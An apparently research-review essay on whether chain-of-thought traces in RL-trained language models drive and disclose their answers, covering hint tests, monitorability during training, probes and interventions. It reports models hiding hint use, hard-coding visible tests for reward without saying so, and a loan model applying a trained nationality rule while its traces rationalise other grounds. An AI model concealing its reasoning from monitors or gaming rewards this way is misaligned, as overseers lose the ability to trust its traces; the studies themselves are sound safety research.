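The tests would give different results even if everyone used the same model and questions. Suppose a model that can't do the sum in the egg problem without writing out the steps writes: "17 × 6 = 102. Then 102 + 5 = 107. Check: 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, which makes 102. So the answer is 107." The model reads its answer from this text, so the trace is load-bearing.

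If an experimenter replaces the whole trace with random text, the model can no longer answer, so the trace looks load-bearing. If the experimenter removes any one sentence, the others still lead to 107, so each sentence has zero necessity and the trace looks decorative. Truncating the trace suggests that only the first half matters. If the experimenter changes 102 to 112 in the first line and lets the model continue, the model catches the mistake when it checks its work and returns to 107, so the change has no lasting effect.

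Reasoning models repeat and check themselves more than other models, so tests that remove single steps or insert errors tend to underestimate how much an RL-trained model depends on its trace as a whole. The rate at which answers change has a different bias, because it falls as a model gets better at answering without a trace.

### Differences in size, base model and later training

The models compared also differ in ways other than RL training. Wang and colleagues found that, in each group, larger models were less affected by both misleading cues and stored answers. DeepSeek-R1 has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest distilled model in Fu and colleagues' comparison, so its size alone could explain its better score.

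Another difference is that distilled models had no further training on human preferences. Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that this may be why they use their traces more, since preference training can reward traces for pleasing readers. Fu and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral-7B. The average effect of randomising its reasoning fell from 39.9% in the base model to 32.4% after SFT and 30.1% after preference training with DPO. This is consistent with preference training having a small effect, although results varied widely between tasks.

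R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B are the most closely matched pair among the released models, with the same size and base model. In Lewis-Lim and colleagues' data, traces helped both models by similar amounts on most of the test sets where they started at similar levels, but helped QwQ moderately more on the logic puzzles. In Fu and colleagues' data, reasoning affected the distilled model's answers on all six tasks and QwQ's on five. Neither result suggests that RL made a large difference to whether answers depend on reasoning. But Alibaba hasn't published the full details of QwQ's training, so outsiders can't tell what traces it imitated before RL, or whether it imitated any.

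## Whether the reasoning discloses what drove the answer

A trace can determine the answer and still mislead a reader about its source. In the egg problem with a note that gives the answer as 117, a reader of the trace would find only an arithmetic slip, even though the note caused the error.

### How a trace carries a hint without naming it

A hint can reach the answer by two routes. It can change what the model writes, and the model then reads its answer from the changed text, or it can act on the answer directly. Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, separates the two. Let $h$ be the hint, $y_h$ the answer it suggests, $t_h$ a trace written with the hint in the prompt, and $t_0$ a trace written without it. Then

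$$\text{indirect effect} = p(y_h \mid q, t_h) - p(y_h \mid q, t_0), \qquad \text{direct effect} = p(y_h \mid q, h, t_0) - p(y_h \mid q, t_0),$$

each averaged over traces. In the egg problem, the experimenter removes the note but keeps the trace with "17 × 6 = 112". If the model still answers 117, the note acted through the trace.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied this kind of analysis to traces that never named the hint and found that part of the hint's influence passed through them. A trace can also name the hint without carrying its influence. For example, the RL-trained models of Lewis-Lim and colleagues acknowledged a planted answer that they had favoured from the start.

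The same paper argues that many explanations that omit the hint are incomplete rather than false. To test this, the experimenters sampled 128 outputs per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-following outputs would name the hint. When the prompt attributed the hint to a Stanford professor, this chance came close to 0.9 for a 4B Gemma model at $k = 16$, but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra samples made little difference.

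The Gemma figure is less impressive than it sounds. If each trace independently had only a 13% chance of naming the hint, a set of 16 would include at least one that did 89% of the time. Someone monitoring a model usually has only the trace that led to its answer, so the rate in single traces matters more for monitoring.

### Hint tests on the models of early 2025

The best-known measurements come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the tests added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. The hints were someone's opinion, an earlier answer to stay consistent with, a visual pattern, metadata, grading code that revealed the answer, and information obtained unethically. When the hint changed the answer,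 Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also found that disclosure rose modestly during reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, then levelled off. Young reports that in environments where the model learned through RL to exploit a hint for reward, it mentioned the exploit in its traces less than 2% of the time.

As in the argument about vestigial reasoning, naming a hint earns no extra reward once the model can take the answer straight from it. The early rise is harder to explain, but perhaps RL first teaches the model to go through everything in the prompt, including the hint, and that habit then stops growing.

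These models date from early 2025, and later ones vary widely in how often they disclose the hint. Young repeated the six-hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all models, it was lowest for consistency hints (35.5%) and hints that appealed to the user's opinion (53.9%).

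Young concludes that training method and model family predict disclosure better than size does. But his table lists RL as the training method for both the lowest and the highest scorer, so knowing that a developer used RL doesn't help much in predicting disclosure. The scores also depend on how the traces are classified. In an earlier comparison that Young cites, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases produced overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

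Readers who see only the final reply are less likely to learn about the hint. A keyword count found the hint acknowledged in about 87.5% of traces, but in only 28.6% of the replies that followed. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it in the reply. Replies could also omit the hint because they are short and leave out most of the trace.

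### Disclosure over the course of training

Comparisons of finished models can't show what RL changed. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 800 steps. Both models had already been through a cold start on long traces. They rewarded only correct answers and format. The training data came from mathematics, code, science or instruction following (tasks with checkable constraints on the output), or from mixtures of these.

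Their main measure is monitorability, which they test mostly with planted hints. A second language model, the monitor, reads the trace and judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The monitor's score is the share of influenced cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores zero.

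| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Everything except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The figures average both models over tests in science, code and general knowledge. They fit the pattern Chen and colleagues reported, an early rise followed by little or no further increase. But the early column probably overstates the rise, because it shows the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy measurements tends to look like an improvement even if nothing has changed. This bias matters less when comparing rows.

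Training data had a large effect on monitorability even though the kind of reward stayed the same. After 600 steps on everything except instruction following, another 600 steps on instruction following alone brought peak monitorability to 0.639 in Qwen3-4B and 0.566 in the distilled model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without that extra stage. Training a model to meet every condition in a prompt may make it more likely to write about whatever the prompt contains, including a hint.

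This would also explain why the gains came with more attention to the prompt but not from the answer to the trace. On that evidence, Xiong and colleagues doubt that RL made the answers depend more on the traces. In another test, they swapped the conclusion at the end of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on this test generally also had high monitorability, while results for the distilled model were mixed. The swap tests dependence more directly than measuring attention does, but it mainly shows whether the model copies its answer from the end of the trace.

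Models usually depend more on their traces on hard questions, as the comparisons of released models showed, but they seem to disclose less about what drove their answers. Monitorability was lower on harder logic puzzles than on easier ones, and lower on GPQA than on easier science questions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model that can't derive the answer falls back on the hint without saying so. Training on hard problems had a similar effect. After 400 steps on problems the distilled model rarely solved, its average monitorability was 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones.

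### When the reward favours a shortcut

Hint tests usually use a cue that the model never saw in training. Jia and colleagues also studied RL in which the shortcut earned reward. They gave Gemma models of 4 and 12 billion parameters faulty programs, together with some of the tests that a repaired program had to pass. The reward depended only on those visible tests, so a model could earn it by fixing the program or by writing a lookup table that returned the expected output for each test.

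The models increasingly wrote lookup tables. The 4B model's pass rate approached 100% on visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on hidden tests. Under ordinary RL, the traces almost never showed the table. In one printed example, the model writes in its trace that the code doesn't handle empty input, then hard-codes all eight visible tests in its answer. The prompt in that example included an instruction not to hard-code the tests, which may be why traces containing a plan to do so were too rare for RL to reinforce.

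CoT Gradient, their modified weight update, didn't stop the cheating, but it led the model to write the table in its trace in nearly all such cases. A reader could see from the drafted table what the program would do, although drafting it isn't the same as admitting to cheating.

Disclosure also fell in their mathematics runs, where training offered no shortcut. As ordinary RL went on, a smaller share of the responses that followed a wrong hint at test time showed the hint's influence. With CoT Gradient, about 90% of such responses still contained the hinted value late in training. Both methods reached the same accuracy, so better answers didn't require less disclosure, at least in this model.

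This decline seems to conflict with the early gains Xiong and colleagues measured after mathematics training. The results may differ because their models had a cold start on long traces and Jia's did not, but the two studies also used different measures. In the OLMo-3 hint study, RL after a cold start left concealment roughly unchanged.

### Loan decisions based on nationality

The most striking case of reasoning that omits what drove the answer is the loan experiment discussed in the essay on vestigial reasoning. Andy Arditi and colleagues report it in *Do models say what they learn?*, which they present as preliminary research. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer, writing an analysis of each application and then recommending approval or rejection. Each application gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses. GRPO rewarded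 the right format and the correct recommendation, which was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and then applied it almost without exception. It never gave nationality as a reason in its traces. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of them, almost the same as before training (42.8%), mostly in an opening summary of the application. The results were essentially the same when the rule favoured Americans.

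To see what the traces contained instead, the researchers compared applications that differed only in nationality. One pair described a 65-year-old administrator who spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The trace for the Canadian version described the deficit as a minor concern and his stable employment as a strength. The trace for the American version described him as close to retirement and the risk of default as relatively high.

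This is the clearest case for the entrenchment hypothesis. The model wrote credit assessments before RL and kept writing them afterwards, even though the outcome reward had changed the basis of its decisions so that one word in the prompt determined nearly every case. A reader who checked the traces one at a time would probably find each of them reasonable.

Another experiment complicates this reading. The researchers took 1,200 outputs whose traces didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the trace, and had the model recommend again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas all of them should have flipped if the prompt alone decided the outcome. Most of nationality's effect therefore passed through the trace's favourable or unfavourable tone, so the trace was load-bearing even though it left out the reason.

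The theory allows for this. A model that recommends approval after a favourable assessment already depends on its trace, so favourable assessments of Canadians have an above-average $V$ and RL makes them more common. The reward doesn't depend on why an assessment is favourable. Traces that openly cited nationality were very rare, so RL had almost none to select.

A commenter on the post objected that the model has already decided by the time it writes the trace, and consults the trace only as a convenient record of that decision. Arditi agreed that the trace works as a "reliable cache". He then repeated the experiment but let the model add to the frozen trace before recommending, and 75% of recommendations stayed the same. His earlier test for the essay suggests that the model can often decide without a trace but usually follows one when it has it. The experiment is stronger evidence for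 the entrenchment of a misleading account than of a decorative trace.

A chat model may avoid citing nationality because its earlier training taught it not to discriminate openly. Arditi and colleagues therefore tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned all but one of them, and its traces still seldom gave the deciding attribute as a reason. The main exception was a rule to approve applicants with a positive net income. Since the traces seldom cited even attributes that a loan officer could properly use, reluctance to discriminate openly can't be the whole explanation.

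The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was if anything too lenient. Under a rule to approve only applicants who spend more than they earn, the traces described deficits as trivial and small surpluses as dangerous. The judge correctly counted this as using net income, but no reader could have worked out the rule from a single trace.

The simplicity of the task limits the result much more. The model needs no intermediate steps to go from one word to one of two decisions, so writing the rule down doesn't help the model apply it. But if a strategy takes several steps, the model may have to write some of them out to complete it. Arditi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that reasoning models which learned to cheat on programming tasks usually stated the plan in their traces. Jia's lookup tables show that smaller models can cheat on code without stating a plan, but copying expected outputs into a table also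 takes little planning. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence about simple biases, which matter in lending and hiring, but weak evidence about schemes that take many steps.

### Answers that contradict the trace

In models that reason about images, the trace can visibly contradict the answer. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on about 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and in some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. A correct answer in the right format earned 1 point, and the right format alone earned 0.1. They used another language model to judge whether the conclusion in the trace matched the final answer. They call this faithfulness, but note that it measures consistency, not how the model uses the trace internally.

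Accuracy rose during RL while consistency between the reasoning and the answer generally fell, even on unaltered questions. Their tests of five released models, all trained with RL from the same Qwen model, suggest why. Replacing the reasoning with an empty or uninformative trace changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons across five benchmarks, and improved it by 5 to 6 points in the other two. A model that can get the answer directly from the image gains little from its trace, so an outcome reward does little to keep the trace and the answer consistent.

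The researchers then tried to make the model harder to mislead. During training, 40% of the questions came with a caption or an opening line of reasoning, which was right half the time. Afterwards the model did almost as well with a wrong caption as with none. It improved less when the wrong statement was at the start of its own trace, possibly because models tend strongly to continue reasoning they have begun. Consistency between the trace and the answer still declined, even though the model had become better at resisting misleading text.

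Trace and answer stayed in agreement when a correct answer earned credit only if the trace supported it. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this consistency reward with the added captions and reasoning, training collapsed onto a shortcut. The model learned to follow the supplied text, which gave it a correct answer and a matching trace whenever the text was correct. A trace and an answer can easily agree if both copy the same source, so their agreement doesn't show whether the model used the image.

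Results varied so much between random seeds that the seed sometimes mattered more than the training data, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The decline isn't inevitable, since closed models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much more consistent on the same tests, though their developers haven't published enough about their training to explain why. A contradiction is less dangerous to a reader than a loan trace, because the reader can see that something other than the stated reasoning produced the answer.

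### Developers' own measurements

OpenAI's *Monitoring monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which studies much larger models, also reports that monitorability improves early in RL. Xiong and colleagues note that longer training often fails to sustain this improvement. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card calls the decrease "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It doesn't attribute the decrease to RL. Forkast reports that Astra also uses recurrent depth, an architecture that makes its traces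 less legible, so the comparison with Sol can't isolate the effect of further RL.

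## Evidence from inside the network

Nearly all the tests so far work on text. An experimenter edits the prompt or the trace and observes what the model writes next, which doesn't establish what the network had already computed. In the egg problem, Model B has computed 107 before it writes a word, but truncation can reveal this only by interrupting the model and making it answer. Internal measurements can track the answer without interrupting the writing. Experimenters can also change a computation directly while leaving the existing text unchanged.

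### Probes and interventions

At every layer, a network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe learns to predict something, such as the model's eventual answer, from these numbers. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a very simple kind on yes-or-no questions. They recorded the activations $x$ at the last token before the trace, then averaged them separately over the questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

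$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}.$$

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly the more closely the activations for a new question point along $w$. If the probe is usually right, the activations contained information about the answer before the trace began, though the model may not use it.

To test whether the model uses the direction $w$, Cox and colleagues replaced $x$ with $x + \alpha w$ as the model wrote, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and sign of the change, and checked whether the answer flipped. Any large disturbance can cause mistakes, so they also tried random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$.

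They tested five instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored 0.81 to 1.00 on questions about anachronisms, social norms and sport, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing a trace generally helped more. Pushing along $w$ flipped more answers than pushing along the random directions. Some models then generated false support for the new answer, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The push also acted on the tokens that state the answer, so part of its effect may have bypassed the trace.

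A model that has an answer before it writes its trace can still follow the trace when the two conflict. On the anachronism questions, probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before the models wrote anything, and replacing the trace with dots changed at most a fifth of the answers. But when the experimenters substituted a trace containing a mistake, every model changed more than half of its answers. The loan model that used its trace as a cache behaved similarly.

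Only one of the models Cox and colleagues examined was a reasoning model. Probes could partly predict its answer in advance, but steering along $w$ rarely changed that answer. This might mean that reasoning models' final answers depend less on their early ones, or only that this steering method is too crude.

### Easy and hard questions in DeepSeek-R1

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied probes to much larger reasoning models: an updated DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Probes that read a single token failed, so the team used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token written so far. They compared the probe's prediction at each point with the answer the model gave when forced to stop there. They also had a monitor model read the same partial trace and judge whether the trace had reached an answer.

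On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe could predict the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, both began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average gap between their rates of improvement, which was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS. On GPQA, then, R1's text revealed the answer about as fast as the answer became readable inside the network, while GPT-OSS's text lagged somewhat behind.

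In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from R1, the probe started with at least 90% confidence in one answer and never fell below that. In one of them, R1 went through all four options three times, and the probe's prediction did not change. The answer did change in other traces. On a question about Python 3, the probe first predicted an option that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step, R1 identified the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

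R1 backtracked or reconsidered about half as often in the consistently confident traces (0.020 times per step, against 0.045 in the others). RL makes such steps more frequent, so it matters whether the model is merely imitating them. Their link with low confidence suggests that they are often more than imitation, but uncertain questions may simply produce both low confidence and reconsideration. The researchers also checked whether the probe's prediction changed within ten steps of a reconsideration, and the results varied by model and benchmark.

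They also tried ending the trace once the probe was confident enough and using the probe's prediction as the answer. With a threshold of 95% on MMLU, this kept 97% of R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% kept the same share of accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, much of the trace comes after the answer is largely settled.

The MMLU test also covered R1's distilled models. In the 1.5B model, the answer was close to unreadable at first and became readable mainly in the second half of the reasoning. In the 7B to 32B models, the probe's accuracy stayed flat until late and then rose, whereas in R1 it was high early on. This difference could mean that RL made the reasoning more decorative, but R1 is also much larger and probably knows more of the answers. Size doesn't explain everything, though, because the 7B, 14B and 32B models had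 similar curves.

### What a probe may be reading

When a reasoning trace discusses several options, the network's activations just before each option is named must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe could therefore detect the next word and appear to have found a decision. To separate the two, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained one probe to predict the next option mentioned and another, at the same position, to predict the final answer.

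On a synthetic puzzle, at positions just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong option, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time and the second 22.1%, close to its chance rate of 18.6%. The final answer could not be read sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, but could be read 85.7% of the time one token before. The model solved 98.7% of these puzzles, so it seems to have worked out the answer late, as one would expect if it used its written steps. However, a probe can miss information that is there.

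When Qwen3-8B answered 467 MMLU questions with its thinking mode on, the order reversed, and the final answer was much easier to read than the next option. This setting is close to that of Boppana and colleagues, whose forced-answer tests also suggested that R1 often had the answer early. The objection therefore probably doesn't overturn their MMLU result, but a late jump in a probe's accuracy needs this control before it can be treated as the moment of decision.

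### When the test changes the route

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a different problem with interventions. They studied GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning as it added three-digit numbers. To add 435 to 111, for example, the model adds 400 to get 511, then 30 to get 541, then 5 to get 546. When they changed one number in the written reasoning, the next result changed to match 39.3% of the time on average.

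Taken alone, this figure understates how much the written steps matter, because 511 appears twice in the trace, once as a result and once as the start of the next sum. Changing the first copy altered the next result in 9.4% of cases, changing the second in 21.1%, and changing both in every case. Similarly, changing only the last statement of the sum had no effect on the final answer, but when the last two statements were changed, the answer followed them in 99.2% of cases. The model relied on the trace when its parts agreed and relied on other information when they conflicted.

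To test whether the edit itself caused this switch, Kang and colleagues controlled the model's attention, which determines how much each position draws on earlier tokens. They recorded attention patterns from 20 undisturbed problems and imposed them on runs in which they had changed the second 511. The model followed the change 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was not fixed. With patterns recorded from other edited runs, it followed the change only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention was not enough to produce the effect.

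The model usually followed changes made directly to the activations in layers 5 to 19, but usually didn't follow earlier changes. Apparently the early layers detect a number that doesn't fit, and later layers then avoid it. This evidence comes mainly from one step of one simple task, and imposing foreign attention patterns can itself do damage. At the step that copies the final sum, imposing them made the model follow the change less often.

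When the model could continue freely after an error, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of 60 hand-labelled outputs and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding a needless step that cancelled the error or by overriding its own result. These cases look like justification of a known answer, but they don't show whether the model would do the same without an edit.

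The same caution applies to MiMo's lower pass rate after RL. RL may have lowered it by making the model react more strongly to edited text, without changing how the model uses unedited traces.

### A model trained to hide its use of hints

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar looked for the internal changes that GRPO made in a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They trained the model to use answer hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It reached 98% accuracy with hints and 38% without, and it never mentioned the hint in its traces.

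Singhal and Kumar used cross-layer transcoders, networks that approximate a model's internal computation with many features, few of which are active at once. The transcoders had been trained to imitate the original Gemma, so they inferred that GRPO had added new computation wherever the transcoders failed to approximate the trained version. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features that were inactive in the original model were active in the trained one on every prompt tested. The pattern of failures was also nearly the same for correct and wrong hints (correlation 0.971), which they call proof of a mechanism that conceals hints whatever their content.

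The correlation can't support that claim. They report that the hint-specific signal was about ten times smaller than the total change, and that the transcoders couldn't distinguish reading a hint from harmless changes in format. Suppose the change in each condition is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 10 and a hint-specific part with a standard deviation of 1, and the two hint-specific parts are unrelated. The correlation would still be 100/(100 + 1), or 0.99. A new writing style could therefore produce the reported correlation without any hiding mechanism, and could also activate the two features on every prompt.

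A better test would be to turn those features off and check whether the model begins to mention hints. The abstract on the ICML website doesn't report such an intervention or the number of prompts. The tool may also be unreliable. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found in a toy model that transcoders can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same output. The study therefore offers a plausible location for the changes GRPO made in one small model built to conceal hints, but little evidence about what an ordinary outcome reward does to imitated reasoning.

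### Editing the trace or erasing the knowledge

Another kind of intervention changes the model's weights. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with the usual tests of contextual faithfulness, which change the prompt or the trace, such as truncation and inserted mistakes. To test parametric faithfulness, experimenters train the model to forget the knowledge in one step of the trace, then ask the question again. The step counts as faithful if the answer changes.

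The two can disagree because a model can use a fact stored in its weights without taking it from its trace. Suppose the question is whether a copper coin will complete a circuit, and the trace begins "Copper conducts electricity". If the fact is in the weights, the model may answer correctly without the sentence, so the sentence looks decorative. If the fact is then erased from the weights, the answer changes, and the same sentence passes the parametric test. The reverse can happen when the prompt supplies a fact about an invented metal. The answer may depend on the trace's copy of that fact, but the weights contain nothing to erase. Parametric faithfulness is therefore closer to a measure of whether the trace discloses the knowledge the model uses than of whether the answer depends on the text, and a decorative trace can pass if it states the right facts. Erasure is also hard to confine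 to one fact, so an answer may change because other knowledge was damaged.

Sun and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to prefer traces that scored well on one measure of faithfulness, then tested them on the others. The training used SFT and DPO, with no outcome reward. Training for parametric faithfulness improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training for contextual faithfulness improved parametric scores in 40 of 48. Among the contextual tests that corrupt the trace, gains on one test carried over to another in only 96 of 144 comparisons. The two kinds of faithfulness are related in practice, but improvement on one test is weak evidence of improvement on another.

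### Internal studies across training stages

None of these studies follows one model through a cold start and then RL while measuring whether its answers depend on its traces, but several cover part of that path. *Why2Speak* fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on decisions to speak or stay silent, without reasoning traces. The decision then became readable as soon as the model had read the prompt, whereas in the original model's thinking mode it became readable only during the trace. This supports the idea that practice at answering directly builds a shortcut. GRPO applied to the original model, without a cold start, barely changed its performance.

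*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tracked attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. New heads appeared after SFT in a fairly fixed pattern, whereas GRPO kept adding and dropping heads according to their contribution to reward. In a Qwen mathematics model, GRPO ended with a small set that overlapped little with the later heads from SFT. The two stages seem to change different parts of a network, but identifying these heads doesn't show whether the answer uses the trace. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports findings that RL can partly repair the forgetting caused by SFT, which is a different problem from decorative reasoning.

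*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) most closely matches the sequence of a supervised cold start followed by RL. It applied probes to OLMo-2-7B before post-training and after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The probe's score for information held in the model's context rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with SFT and then levelled off. Failures to recall that information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 with SFT, then to 49 with DPO and 48 with RLVR. Most of the change came before RL, but the study measured recall, not reasoning.

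Researchers could run the missing experiment on the public checkpoints of Olmo 3 Think, provided they measured DPO separately and fitted a new probe at each stage. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Nabi that GRPO can rotate the direction a probe reads while a refitted probe stays just as accurate. Researchers who reused an old probe could therefore conclude that the answer had become harder to read early in the trace when only its internal coding had changed.
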